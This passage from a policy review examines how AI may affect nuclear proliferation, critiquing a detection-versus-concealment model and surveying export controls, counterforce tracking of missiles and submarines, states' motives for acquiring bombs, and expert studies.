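t = −ln(0.236) / 0.23 = 6.27 years

Before that date, detectors catch nearly every attempt, so the expected number of undetected attempts hardly grows. Afterwards the chance of detection soon falls close to its 10% floor, and each year adds about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The remaining 3.73 years add 0.17, the published figure, though integrating the whole curve gives slightly less, about 0.16. An expected 0.17 undetected attempts means roughly a 16% chance of at least one in the decade.

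The same shortcut works for the other scenarios as long as the rate of attempts stays constant. The risk is roughly 0.045 times the number of years left after P overtakes D, so it depends almost entirely on when that happens.

### Faster AI and better detection

Allison and Herzog also modelled a crash programme of investment in detection, which they call a "moonshot". D gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and ends at 82, while κ rises to 0.6. In a further variation, more states try to proliferate when detection is weak, and the rate of attempts rises towards four times its usual level as the proliferator's lead passes 40 points.

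| Speed of AI progress | Ordinary detection | Heavy investment | Ordinary detection, weakness invites attempts | Heavy investment, weakness invites attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Fast | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The worst figure, 1.44 undetected attempts, corresponds to a 76% chance of at least one.

Heavy investment does little in the fast case because it delays the point at which P overtakes D by only about four months, from 1.07 years with ordinary detection to 1.41 years with the crash programme. In the medium case, it delays that point from about 4.4 years to 7.2 and halves the risk.

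Allison and Herzog recommend acting early. They write that when growth is steep, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size does. This is true in the fast case, but moving the first ordinary upgrade from year 3 to year 1 lowers the risk by only about 0.006.

### Checking the equations

The article gives the detection formula twice, and the first version has the wrong sign. That version implies that the better a proliferator hides, the more likely it is to be caught, which would make the fast scenario the safest of the three, with a risk of about 0.05. An appendix repeats the wrong sign, and the worked example omits a minus sign but still reaches the right answer. The second version, given above, is correct and matches the published results, so these errors don't affect them.

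Some other discrepancies do affect the advice. Allison and Herzog write that raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fast scenarios. By their own formula, it would cut the share of well-hidden attempts that escape detection by about 6%, from 90% to 85%. Halving the risk would take a floor of 55%. Their case for raising the floor, which they recommend as one of the two most effective measures, therefore looks much weaker.

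The 1.44 is also a little high. The printed formula and parameters give about 1.34, so the simulation may have used slightly different values. The ranking of the scenarios stays the same.

The starting point is harder to defend. Allison and Herzog say they chose κ to match the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90% of significant diversions. But at a gap of −30, their formula puts the chance of detection above 99.99%, far higher than the agency's goal or Narang's nine failures in ten. A flatter curve that starts at 90% leaves the slow-case risk almost unchanged, at about 0.18. Heavy investment then cuts that risk by about 70%, which is still a good return but leaves far more risk than the published 98% cut.

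The near-zero result also depends on the ten-year horizon. With slow growth and heavy investment, P overtakes D after 10.3 years, contrary to the article's claim that it never does. Over fifteen years without further upgrades, the risk would be about 0.21, compared with 0.39 under ordinary detection.

### The ceiling on concealment

The finding that detection fails under fast progress follows mainly from the model's limits on P and D. P can rise to 120, while D stops at 82 even with heavy investment. In the fast scenario, P passes 100 within three years, so no scheduled upgrade could raise D to match it.

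Allison and Herzog call the ceiling a stylised stand-in for the limits that physics and materials impose, and they tested values from 100 to 140. All of these are above 82, so their test could not show the effect of tighter limits. Recalculating the fast scenario with lower ceilings and a constant rate of attempts gives very different results.

| Ceiling on P | Ordinary detection | Heavy investment |
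|---|---|---|
| 120 (published) | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 70 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

With a ceiling of 70, heavy investment removes about 90% of the risk even though AI progresses just as fast. Nobody has measured what the ceiling should be, and 70 has no better support than 120. The model can't be used to find out whether detection can keep up with fast AI, because the answer is built into its assumptions.

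A lower ceiling seems at least as plausible, because P combines two abilities. Allison and Herzog define it as the ability to avoid detection, yet most of their reasons for expecting it to grow, such as help with weapon design or simulation, concern the ability to build a weapon. An AI model that solves a design problem doesn't hide an enrichment plant or its suppliers. The two abilities are related, since AI might reduce the number of people who know about the program and 3D printing might replace some suspicious imports, but they probably don't rise at the same rate.

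### Why the authors call it a heuristic

Allison and Herzog write that the index "is not intended as a predictive tool", and the web page for their simulation, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (2025), calls the model "a conceptual framework, not a forecast". No data exist for estimating most of the parameters. Allison and Herzog left out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics to isolate the effect of technology, and they accept that real attempts aren't independent of one another.

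The model also treats an attempt as a single event with one chance of detection, but real programmes last for years. If the 10% floor were a yearly chance, a seven-year programme would have about a 52% chance of being caught even with the best concealment. Even an undetected attempt may not produce a bomb. Most of the later projects in Hymans's count failed, often for reasons unrelated to inspectors.

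The slow scenario assumes that language models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, a level they have already passed. In the fast scenario, P overtakes D about a year after the 2025 starting point, which is roughly now. AI has advanced fast enough since 2025 to make the fast scenario worth taking seriously. There is no public evidence that secret nuclear programmes now have an even chance of staying hidden, though programmes that had stayed hidden would not produce any.

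### Controls on AI itself

Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fast scenario, governments would gain more by slowing the technology's spread, for instance through export controls or limits on model weights, or by reducing states' reasons to want a bomb. They suggest extending the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among supplier states, to open-weight models that someone could adapt for weapons work.

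Their simulations don't include any such controls, but the equations allow a rough estimate of the effect. If controls delayed the whole rise of P by six months, the fast-case risk would fall from 0.40 to 0.38. If they permanently lengthened the doubling time from seven months to 25, it would fall to 0.26, or to 0.13 with heavy investment in detection. A short delay therefore reduces the risk about as little as the crash programme did. Halving the baseline rate of attempts halves the risk in every scenario, which supports the political half of their advice.

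Others had already proposed controlling AI much as governments control nuclear technology, usually because they feared terrorism or AI itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend tracking advanced chips as governments track fissile material, guarding model weights against theft, and building safeguards into the models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) copies the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty more closely. Under its "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that track their chips and accept an international agency's safeguards could buy the most advanced ones.

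The United States has tried controls of both kinds in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Fears of cyberattack reportedly prompted the order, which had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. It showed that a government can cut off access to a hosted model within days, whereas a supplier cannot cut off access to a centrifuge it has already delivered.

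In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed restrictions on data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

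### Where the likeness to fissile material fails

Michael Horowitz, who directs Perry World House, and Lauren Kahn reject the whole approach in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They give three reasons. First, AI has uses in almost every part of the economy, whereas the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is in weapons. Second, AI has no input that suppliers can withhold the way they can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Third, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

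The second reason matters most here. Advanced chips come close to being such an input, because one Taiwanese company makes most of them on machines from a single Dutch supplier. But Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling into China, expect Chinese companies to catch up, and point out that better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Horowitz and Kahn see export controls as a way to gain time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that chips are also harder to detect at a border than nuclear material, because they aren't radioactive.

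That work identifies a deeper difference in the release of model weights. Someone who obtains scientific papers on nuclear weapons still has to make the fissile material, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights skips the expense of training and needs far less computing power to run the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. Licensing might also be challenged in American courts because, according to Vagle (2026) in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

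Nuclear suppliers can also separate peaceful from military uses to some extent. For example, the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel for light-water reactors and agree not to enrich uranium (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). There is no comparable way to make an AI model good at chemistry but useless for weapons.

Horowitz and Kahn are less convincing about weapons of mass destruction. They compare AI to a larger supply of physics PhDs, which would also make such weapons easier to build but which nobody regulates like a weapon. However, a country needs many years to train a generation of physicists, while it can download a model in an afternoon. Their third reason concerns AI as a strategic asset in its own right, so it has no bearing on whether a model could help build a bomb.

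### "Vertical" and "horizontal" AI

The terms "vertical proliferation" and "horizontal proliferation" can also be applied loosely to AI capability itself. Vertical proliferation would then mean that the leading developers' models become more capable, and horizontal proliferation that a given capability reaches more countries, companies and individuals. Neither involves a nuclear weapon, but the shared terms make the two senses easy to confuse in a discussion of how AI affects nuclear weapons.

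In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner draws nearly the same distinction, between policies aimed at the frontier (the best models at any given time) and policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching what it can do falls quickly afterwards. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls the second trend the "access effect", in which more and more actors can reproduce a capability as the computing power it requires falls.

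Vertical and horizontal proliferation are only loosely connected for nuclear weapons. American laboratories can improve a warhead for thirty years without making uranium enrichment any easier for Libya. With AI, new capabilities at the frontier tend to become widely accessible soon afterwards. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb required less and less uranium, until anyone who owned a large plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

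A weapons programme needs a fixed level of AI capability, enough to solve its particular problems. Chip controls might affect which countries can train the best models, but they would do little to stop a government from running a model that was the best a year or two earlier. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that restrictions can cause a delay of a few months at most. For a longer delay, they argue, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to hosted ones. By the rough test above, even a six-month delay would reduce the risk by only about 0.02.

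Toner would use the delay as an "adaptation buffer", time to prepare for what everyone will soon be able to do. She suggests stronger cyber defences and closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA. For nuclear weapons, most of the equivalent measures already exist, as controls on fissile material and on the equipment for making it. Tighter physical controls would presumably lower the ceiling on P in Allison and Herzog's model. Lowering that ceiling made investment in detection worthwhile again, even when AI progressed at its fastest.

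## Strategic theory: vulnerable arsenals and new reasons to seek weapons

Technical help matters only to a government that wants nuclear weapons, or wants more of them. AI could also change what governments want, by making them feel less safe. The evidence consists of strategic argument, a few simulations and opinion polls. No government has publicly said it is building nuclear weapons because of AI.

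### Why a vulnerable arsenal might grow

An arsenal deters a nuclear attack only if enough of it would survive to hit back, so nuclear powers care a great deal about this second-strike capability. It is threatened by counterforce attacks, which target the weapons themselves. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their weapons.

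States protect their missiles from attack by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them, or building so many that some will survive. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, two political scientists' summary of their own article, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who wanted to leave only about two of 200 silos intact would have needed some 9,800 warheads at the 1985 rate, but only 400 at the 2017 rate.

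Most of that improvement came from guidance, not AI. AI matters more for missiles that move, because their safety depends on the enemy not finding them. Suppose a country wants 20 of its missiles to survive an attack:

| Share the attacker could destroy | Missiles needed for 20 to survive |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50 |
| 80% | 100 |
| 90% | 200 |
| 95% | 400 |

These figures are illustrative and assume the attacker adds enough warheads to keep pace. The number of missiles the defender needs rises fastest when the attacker is already good at finding them, so a modest advance in tracking could justify a large build-up.

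Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. They accepted that this might provoke an arms race but thought one "nearly inevitable" anyway, because conventional forces need the same sensors and precision weapons. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, is less fatalistic. It treats the danger as depending partly on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and recommends using AI to make satellites and computer networks more resilient.

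### Mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described how AI might find these launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and it knows what the launchers look like because China parades them through Beijing. A model trained on this material could narrow down where a launcher might be. An attacker would then bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, and would need fewer of them if the area were smaller.

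Both doubt that this would work well enough for anyone to risk it, and the physics partly supports them. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that darkness and cloud block satellite cameras' view of land about 70% of the time. Radar avoids that problem but requires many satellites. MacDonald's *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, simulated radar satellites following mobile launchers and modelled nuclear attacks on the launchers' possible locations. Tracking took 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. Even then, MacDonald thought such a system unlikely to upset the nuclear balance, because the countermeasures were cheap or already available.

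The cost of radar satellites may not be much of an obstacle for long. Fetter and Sankaran describe commercial ones that cost $5–10 million each and can survey about a hundredth of the area covered by each large satellite in a 2007 study for the US Congress. Matching that study's 21 satellites would take about 2,100 small ones, which would cost $10–21 billion before launch, compared with $33–46 billion to design and build the original system. But the original system would have seen moving targets at most 67% of the time, and the area comparison doesn't show whether small radars could follow a slow truck.

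Countermeasures are the better reason for doubt. A country can cover roads with netting or build decoy launchers, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile carried in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran add that generative AI could produce fake radio traffic, with hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one. They also cite an estimate that software that mistook 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies a million other vehicles per launcher, so there would be far fewer false targets in a remote forest than near a city.

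In 2021, an American target-recognition program was right 25% of the time when it reported 90% confidence. Image models have improved enormously since then. The harder problem is that a country has no reason to display its wartime camouflage in peacetime, so even an excellent model would first encounter it in a nuclear war.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI could improve deception enough to offset better surveillance. Winter-Levy and Lalwani report a stronger version of his view, in which parts of the search for nuclear forces may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy would not go that far. Winter-Levy's caution seems right, because a problem that is intractable in its worst cases can still be solvable in the cases that arise in practice. Geist's argument about deception doesn't require the search to be intractable.

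### Submarines

Fetter and Sankaran calculate that American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within range of Russia. If a future magnetic sensor could detect a submarine five kilometres away, compared with a few hundred metres for conventional magnetic sensors, it would cover about 79 square kilometres. Watching the whole area would then take nearly four million sensors. Searching it once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater ones. AI could interpret the readings, but it would not remove the need to build and maintain the drones.

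Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more optimistic about finding submarines. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, although Fetter and Sankaran say that one moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable wave. Pimpale says that lasers in orbit could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. But he acknowledges that satellites would find submarines only briefly, and that underwater drones would then have to follow them.

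Submarines have been vulnerable before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy could often follow Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Lieber and Press write that at times it trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, though Winter-Levy thinks the advantage was never great enough for a disarming first strike. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous for the attacker. Small fleets are more exposed because an enemy has far fewer submarines to find. Britain, which has no other nuclear force, usually keeps just one missile submarine on patrol.

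### Missile defence and cheap engineering

An attacker that failed to destroy every missile could try to shoot down the rest. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think American defences might stop a lone missile but not a barrage, partly because decoys cost less than interceptors. AI could help tell decoys from warheads, but it would need reliable data on both, and adversaries could disguise their tests to mislead it.

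Pimpale thinks most of these obstacles are financial. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, so a country with a large lead in AI could afford radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space at the same time. Countries without comparable AI would pay the old prices for their countermeasures.

His own figures don't quite support this. In his example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the cost of an interceptor a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the other side could still add decoys.

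Pimpale also examines the accounts of two space launch companies, where research and administration account for about 50% to 70% of spending. Eliminating both would make the companies' products two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut production costs by about 70% to 80%. Large savings are plausible because some of those costs are for engineers and overpriced components, but welding and materials would limit the savings well before software did.

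### Fear without a working first strike

Winter-Levy expects second-strike capabilities to survive, but only because threatened states will disperse their launchers and build more decoys and warheads. That response is an arms race, and it can begin before the threat is real. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead.

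AI could make such mistakes more likely. Bombers can be photographed and counted, whereas an improvement in how the United States analyses its satellite images might leave no outward sign. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where every Chinese weapon was. But China can't rely on a president's doubts, and might build more missiles in case he believed it. (Whether AI should have any part in launch decisions is a separate risk, and one that Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say is not currently a Pentagon priority.)

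There are sensible alternatives to building more missiles. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defence research institute, sets out the optimists' view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, since an attacker can't be sure of destroying all of it. An essay excerpted in Russia Matters' *The Case Against a New Arms Race* accepts that sensors may soon find nuclear missiles but reaches the opposite conclusion to Lieber and Press. It argues that if missiles are becoming easier to destroy, buying more of them distracts from drones and other new weapons.

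Governments have tended to side with the pessimists. The United States has long had a policy of damage limitation, the idea that losing two cities is far better than losing 20, although most academic strategists doubt its value. Chinese planners therefore have some reason to assume that the United States would use better tracking if it were available.

China's build-up is the most obvious possible example of this effect. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China's deployed arsenal to double from about 350 to 700 warheads within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. NIPP (2024), an American research institute that favours a strong nuclear force, objects that Russia and China began expanding well before the current American modernisation, so American counterforce can't have caused this. The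 objection misses part of the argument, because American warheads had become much more accurate long before that programme.

However, AI is unlikely to be the original cause, because China was already digging its new silo fields in 2021, before today's AI models existed. Silos also don't move, so better tracking adds little to the danger they face, though China may have built them partly because it had lost confidence in its mobile missiles. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) similarly describes AI as entering a nuclear competition that was already under way.

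Britain comes closer to an official example. When it raised its stockpile ceiling to 260 warheads in 2021, its defence review cited "technological and doctrinal threats" among the reasons, and the defence secretary pointed to Russian missile defences. He didn't mention AI, but the reasoning was the same, that Britain might need more warheads because fewer might get through.

### Why states seek a first bomb

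In 1996, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan published the most influential account of why countries without nuclear weapons seek them. He described three models. In the security model, a state builds the bomb because it faces a threat it can't otherwise deter. In the domestic politics model, it does so because scientists, officers or politicians stand to gain from a weapons programme. In the norms model, a government seeks or rejects the bomb because of what the choice symbolises, such as modernity and status or, for some countries, responsible restraint.

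The same case can fit several models. India tested its first nuclear device in 1974, ten years after China's first test, which is slow for a response to an urgent threat. Sagan gave weight to the domestic troubles of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, whose popularity rose after the test.

In 2017, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added opportunity to the security explanation. They argued that a state acquires the bomb only if it faces a serious threat that no ally reliably covers and its enemies can't or won't stop it first. A weak state without a protector may badly want the bomb but not get it, because trying would invite an attack.

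On that theory, a rival's lead in AI would make the threat worse but would also help the rival find and destroy a weapons programme, or the first few weapons. Lieber and Press likewise expect countries with small arsenals to struggle to protect them. A government that fears AI-assisted counterforce might therefore want a bomb more but get less protection from it.

The other two models are harder to apply. Politicians could use fear of falling behind in AI to win support for a bomb, but a country that wants technological prestige could also seek that prestige through AI.

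### Would a rival's lead in AI be a reason?

The best argument that advanced AI would give more countries reason to seek nuclear weapons comes from Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case that deterrence will last. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet can rarely force it to do anything it strongly opposes. If nuclear weapons continue to limit what a technologically dominant country can demand, the countries without them have the most to fear from that dominance. Goldstein and Salib make a related argument about existing nuclear powers in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025). If very advanced AI undermines these powers' nuclear threats, they expect them to take dangerous steps to keep those threats credible.

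But the two leaders in AI, the United States and China, already have nuclear weapons and very strong conventional forces, so their non-nuclear rivals had reasons to want a bomb before AI added another.

Iran is the closest thing to a test of whether AI-assisted targeting gives states a new reason to seek nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war and Israel struck thousands more, with AI helping to analyse and assign them. Bunn judged that the war had increased Iran's desire for a weapon. But a country bombed this heavily would presumably want a deterrent whether or not AI had helped choose the targets.

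### South Korea and Poland

South Korea has the longest-running public debate over acquiring nuclear weapons. In the Asan Institute's 2025 poll, about 76% of South Koreans supported a national nuclear arsenal. The institute had already found a majority in favour in 2010, when AI could not have been the reason. But in a 2024 CSIS survey, only about a third of the country's policy elite were in favour.

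In an earlier Chicago Council survey, published in 2022, 39% of supporters chose threats other than North Korea as their main reason, 26% chose national prestige and 23% chose the North Korean threat. The first and last answers fit Sagan's security model, and the second fits his norms model. The survey didn't cover AI, so it can't show whether a Chinese lead would change anyone's mind. Respondents could also express support without facing any consequences.

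President Lee Jae-myung has rejected a South Korean bomb, but in November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process leading to civil uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Those capabilities would increase the country's nuclear latency whatever happens with AI.

Poland's debate is newer. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament in March 2025 that the country should look at nuclear options, and linked this to changes in American policy. *Nuclear proliferation gathers pace globally* (Rao, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Poland's president wanted an independent capability against an "aggressive, imperial Russia", while Estonia and Latvia were open to French protection. The threat in this debate is Russia, which nobody considers the leader in AI.

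In both countries, the simplest explanation is doubt about whether the United States would risk a nuclear war to defend an ally. AI could increase that doubt. If a Chinese lead in AI left American forces more exposed, South Koreans might trust Washington's promise less. But AI could also reduce the doubt by helping the United States destroy North Korea's missiles, which would make defending South Korea less risky. CNAS advises American officials to discuss these questions with allies. That seems worthwhile, but better software is unlikely to reassure a government that doubts Washington's willingness to fight.

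A better test would be to ask people in these countries whether they would want a bomb under different combinations of American commitment and Chinese or Russian progress in AI. Without such a test, there is no good way to estimate how much AI contributes to the motive, though its contribution seems small for now, judging from the public debates.

### Could something replace nuclear weapons?

New technology could also make states less interested in nuclear weapons. In *Disarmament by Replacement*, Heather Williams (2026) argues that governments have often given up weapons they no longer needed but almost never ones they still valued. Her examples include zeppelins, dreadnought battleships and offensive biological weapons. On this view, states might give up nuclear weapons once something else did the same job better.

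Williams, who directs the nuclear programme at CSIS, suggests that advanced conventional weapons, synthetic biological agents, and something invented by a "helpful" AI agent might each take over some of the roles of nuclear weapons. Those roles include deterring attack, conferring prestige and destroying deeply buried bunkers.

She warns that the replacements could be less humane, easier to use and harder for people to control. They might also spread more widely. A nuclear programme needs fissile material, which inspectors can look for, while a biological weapon or an AI design might need nothing as easy to detect. Horizontal nuclear proliferation would then slow because governments had found another way to threaten mass destruction.

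For a long time, new weapons would probably replace nuclear weapons only in part. Precise conventional weapons might destroy a bunker but frighten an enemy less than nuclear weapons do. Countries that feared the new weapons but couldn't make them might even become less willing to give up their nuclear arsenals, which would be their cheapest available counter. The historical cases are a weak guide because none of the discarded weapons could deter an invasion as well as nuclear weapons can.

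### How each direction feeds the other

Larger arsenals can alarm neighbours into seeking nuclear weapons, and new nuclear states can give existing powers a reason to expand their own arsenals. If AI sped up either process, its effects could spread to countries with no interest in AI.

The first link has mixed support. India cited China's nuclear weapons when it tested in 1998, and Pakistan tested 17 days after India began. But these governments were responding to a rival having the bomb, and it is much harder to show that growth in the rival's stockpile mattered. Pakistan and North Korea both became nuclear powers while the worldwide number of warheads was falling, which counts against the link. If the size of arsenals matters at all, it is probably the size of a particular enemy's arsenal.

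Heather Williams argues that if the United States refuses to disarm, the Non-Proliferation Treaty might weaken and more states might build the bomb, as India's diplomats warned in the 1960s. But if it disarms alone, allies that rely on its protection might build their own weapons. Cuts in an arsenal could therefore either prevent or cause horizontal proliferation.

The second link is easier to document. When the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, it cited threats from countries like North Korea as a reason. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered torpedo and other new Russian weapons as a response to American missile defences. Pakistan said it had developed a missile with several warheads because of missile defences in its region, meaning India's. Both governments responded to a technology that might stop their missiles, without waiting to see whether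 it worked. Their leaders may have wanted the new weapons anyway and used missile defences as a convenient justification, but AI could provide a similar one.

American progress in using AI to track nuclear weapons might lead China to enlarge its arsenal, which might then persuade South Korea to build its own. Each step is plausible, but China has not said that it is responding to AI, and the South Koreans who told pollsters in December 2021 that they feared threats other than North Korea had already lived beside a nuclear-armed China for decades.

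## What experts expect

No published test of AI follows a weapons programme from start to finish, so several organisations have asked specialists what they expect. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), the fullest of these efforts, is a year-long study of how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years.

### "Efficiency, Not Accessibility"

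Bajema works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, and Zarka at VCDNP, the Vienna research centre that published the study. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded it. The two researchers first reviewed the literature and conducted interviews, then sent specialists a survey of about 150 questions. Finally, they held a workshop where people from government, universities and industry worked through near-future scenarios. Between 20 and 42 people answered each nuclear question. The respondents included engineers, policy specialists and AI experts, mostly from the United States and allied countries. Bajema and Zarka deliberately favoured people who advise governments because they thought much of the existing literature was speculation.

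Their heading for the nuclear findings is "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". AI might make parts of a programme faster or cheaper, but it would not open the work to people who couldn't otherwise do it. The expected help varied by stage:

- In research, most respondents thought predictive models could help with design simulations if good data were available. They expected only modest help from generative models.
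- In production, they expected better manufacturing, maintenance and supply management, and some help in running enrichment plants. They doubted that AI-assisted 3D printing would be much use for the most sensitive parts, such as plutonium pits.
- In weaponisation and delivery, the study expects improvements to warhead design, missile guidance and targeting.

AI can't supply fissile material at any stage, and Bajema and Zarka conclude that it doesn't significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a nuclear weapons programme. Respondents expected the largest near-term effects across all three kinds of weapon to be in operational planning and disinformation, neither of which is proliferation.

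### Helping novices and raising the ceiling

Bajema and Zarka distinguish two effects AI might have. It might give unskilled people abilities they lacked, or it might "raise the ceiling" by improving what skilled and well-funded programmes can already do. They use "uplift" only for the first, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

The experts mostly expected AI to help advanced states more than weaker states or terrorist groups. The survey summary calls it "an accelerator, not an equaliser". An advanced state can train its own models on classified data and has staff who will notice when the output is wrong. A weaker state or a terrorist group would probably rely on public models and might not spot the models' mistakes. Many of those interviewed said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice.

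The nuclear powers already have the secret data, experienced designers and fissile material, and their laboratories have begun using AI tools. This implies that AI's early effect will be larger on vertical than on horizontal proliferation.

However, a list of nuclear trends in an appendix to the same paper suggests the opposite, with "potentially greater impact" for countries newly seeking the bomb than for established nuclear powers, which have already optimised their designs. The paper doesn't reconcile the two views, but they are compatible if a "capable" country need not be nuclear-armed. A rich industrial country without a bomb has the engineers and computers to use AI well, and has more left to learn about weapon design than the United States does.

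A capable newcomer might therefore gain more from AI than an old nuclear power would, at least in design. The effects will probably still appear first in existing arsenals, because nuclear-armed governments already have weapons programs and a newcomer would have to decide to start one. The appendix's argument also applies mainly to warhead designs, since missiles and guidance systems still have room for improvement.

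### Interviews, a roundtable and workshops

Shaw and colleagues finished their 32 interviews for the Nuclear Threat Initiative before June 2025. They asked mostly about what might make nuclear weapons use more or less likely, and set aside whether AI helps low-capability groups acquire a bomb. Many of the experts feared for the safety of existing arsenals. One worry was that an enemy could use commercial data to find, deceive or blackmail the people who run nuclear forces. Soon after the interviews ended, Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones launched from lorries and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers, so conventional threats to nuclear forces were no longer hypothetical.

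These experts were more worried about horizontal proliferation than those in the Vienna study. Several were seriously concerned that AI and advanced manufacturing could make secret uranium enrichment easier by steering researchers away from dead ends or finding new methods. One pointed out that a bomb programme needs far less enrichment than a civil power programme, so its plant could be small. But the interviewees also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise. Kemp, who had found that most states could build a basic centrifuge anyway, was among them. The report does not attribute the warnings about enrichment or give the number of people who shared them.

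One interviewee hoped the United States would fully digitise its weapons complex, making it quick and cheap enough to push rivals into negotiating. Under this report's definitions, that would be vertical proliferation, though it might end if the negotiations succeeded.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable held in Washington in February 2026 with more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. They identified eight uses of AI in nuclear forces and thought the risks varied greatly. Weapons research seemed less risky, while advising leaders in a crisis could carry extreme risks. They were thinking mainly of accidents and escalation, so a model that helps design a better warhead would rank low on their scale, even though it is a clear case of vertical proliferation. They also discussed the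 danger that AI could erode second-strike capability, but the findings don't address whether AI would help a new state build a bomb.

Two papers describe the workshops that the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, held with VCDNP in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports that AI developers and nuclear security experts previously had little contact. The organisers considered only the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities, partly because they could discuss these without classified knowledge of weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) concludes that the main obstacle for such attackers is getting the material, and that AI is more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones. Some experts weren't sure how much the newest models added,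 since older software could already sift large amounts of data.

| Study | Participants | Funder | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajema and Zarka | 20–42 per nuclear question | US Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Building weapons |
| Shaw and colleagues | 32 interviewees | Hess Foundation and two couples | Use of nuclear weapons |
| Federation of American Scientists | More than 60 | Future of Life Institute | AI in nuclear forces |
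| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers and nuclear security experts | Frontier Model Forum | Theft and sabotage |

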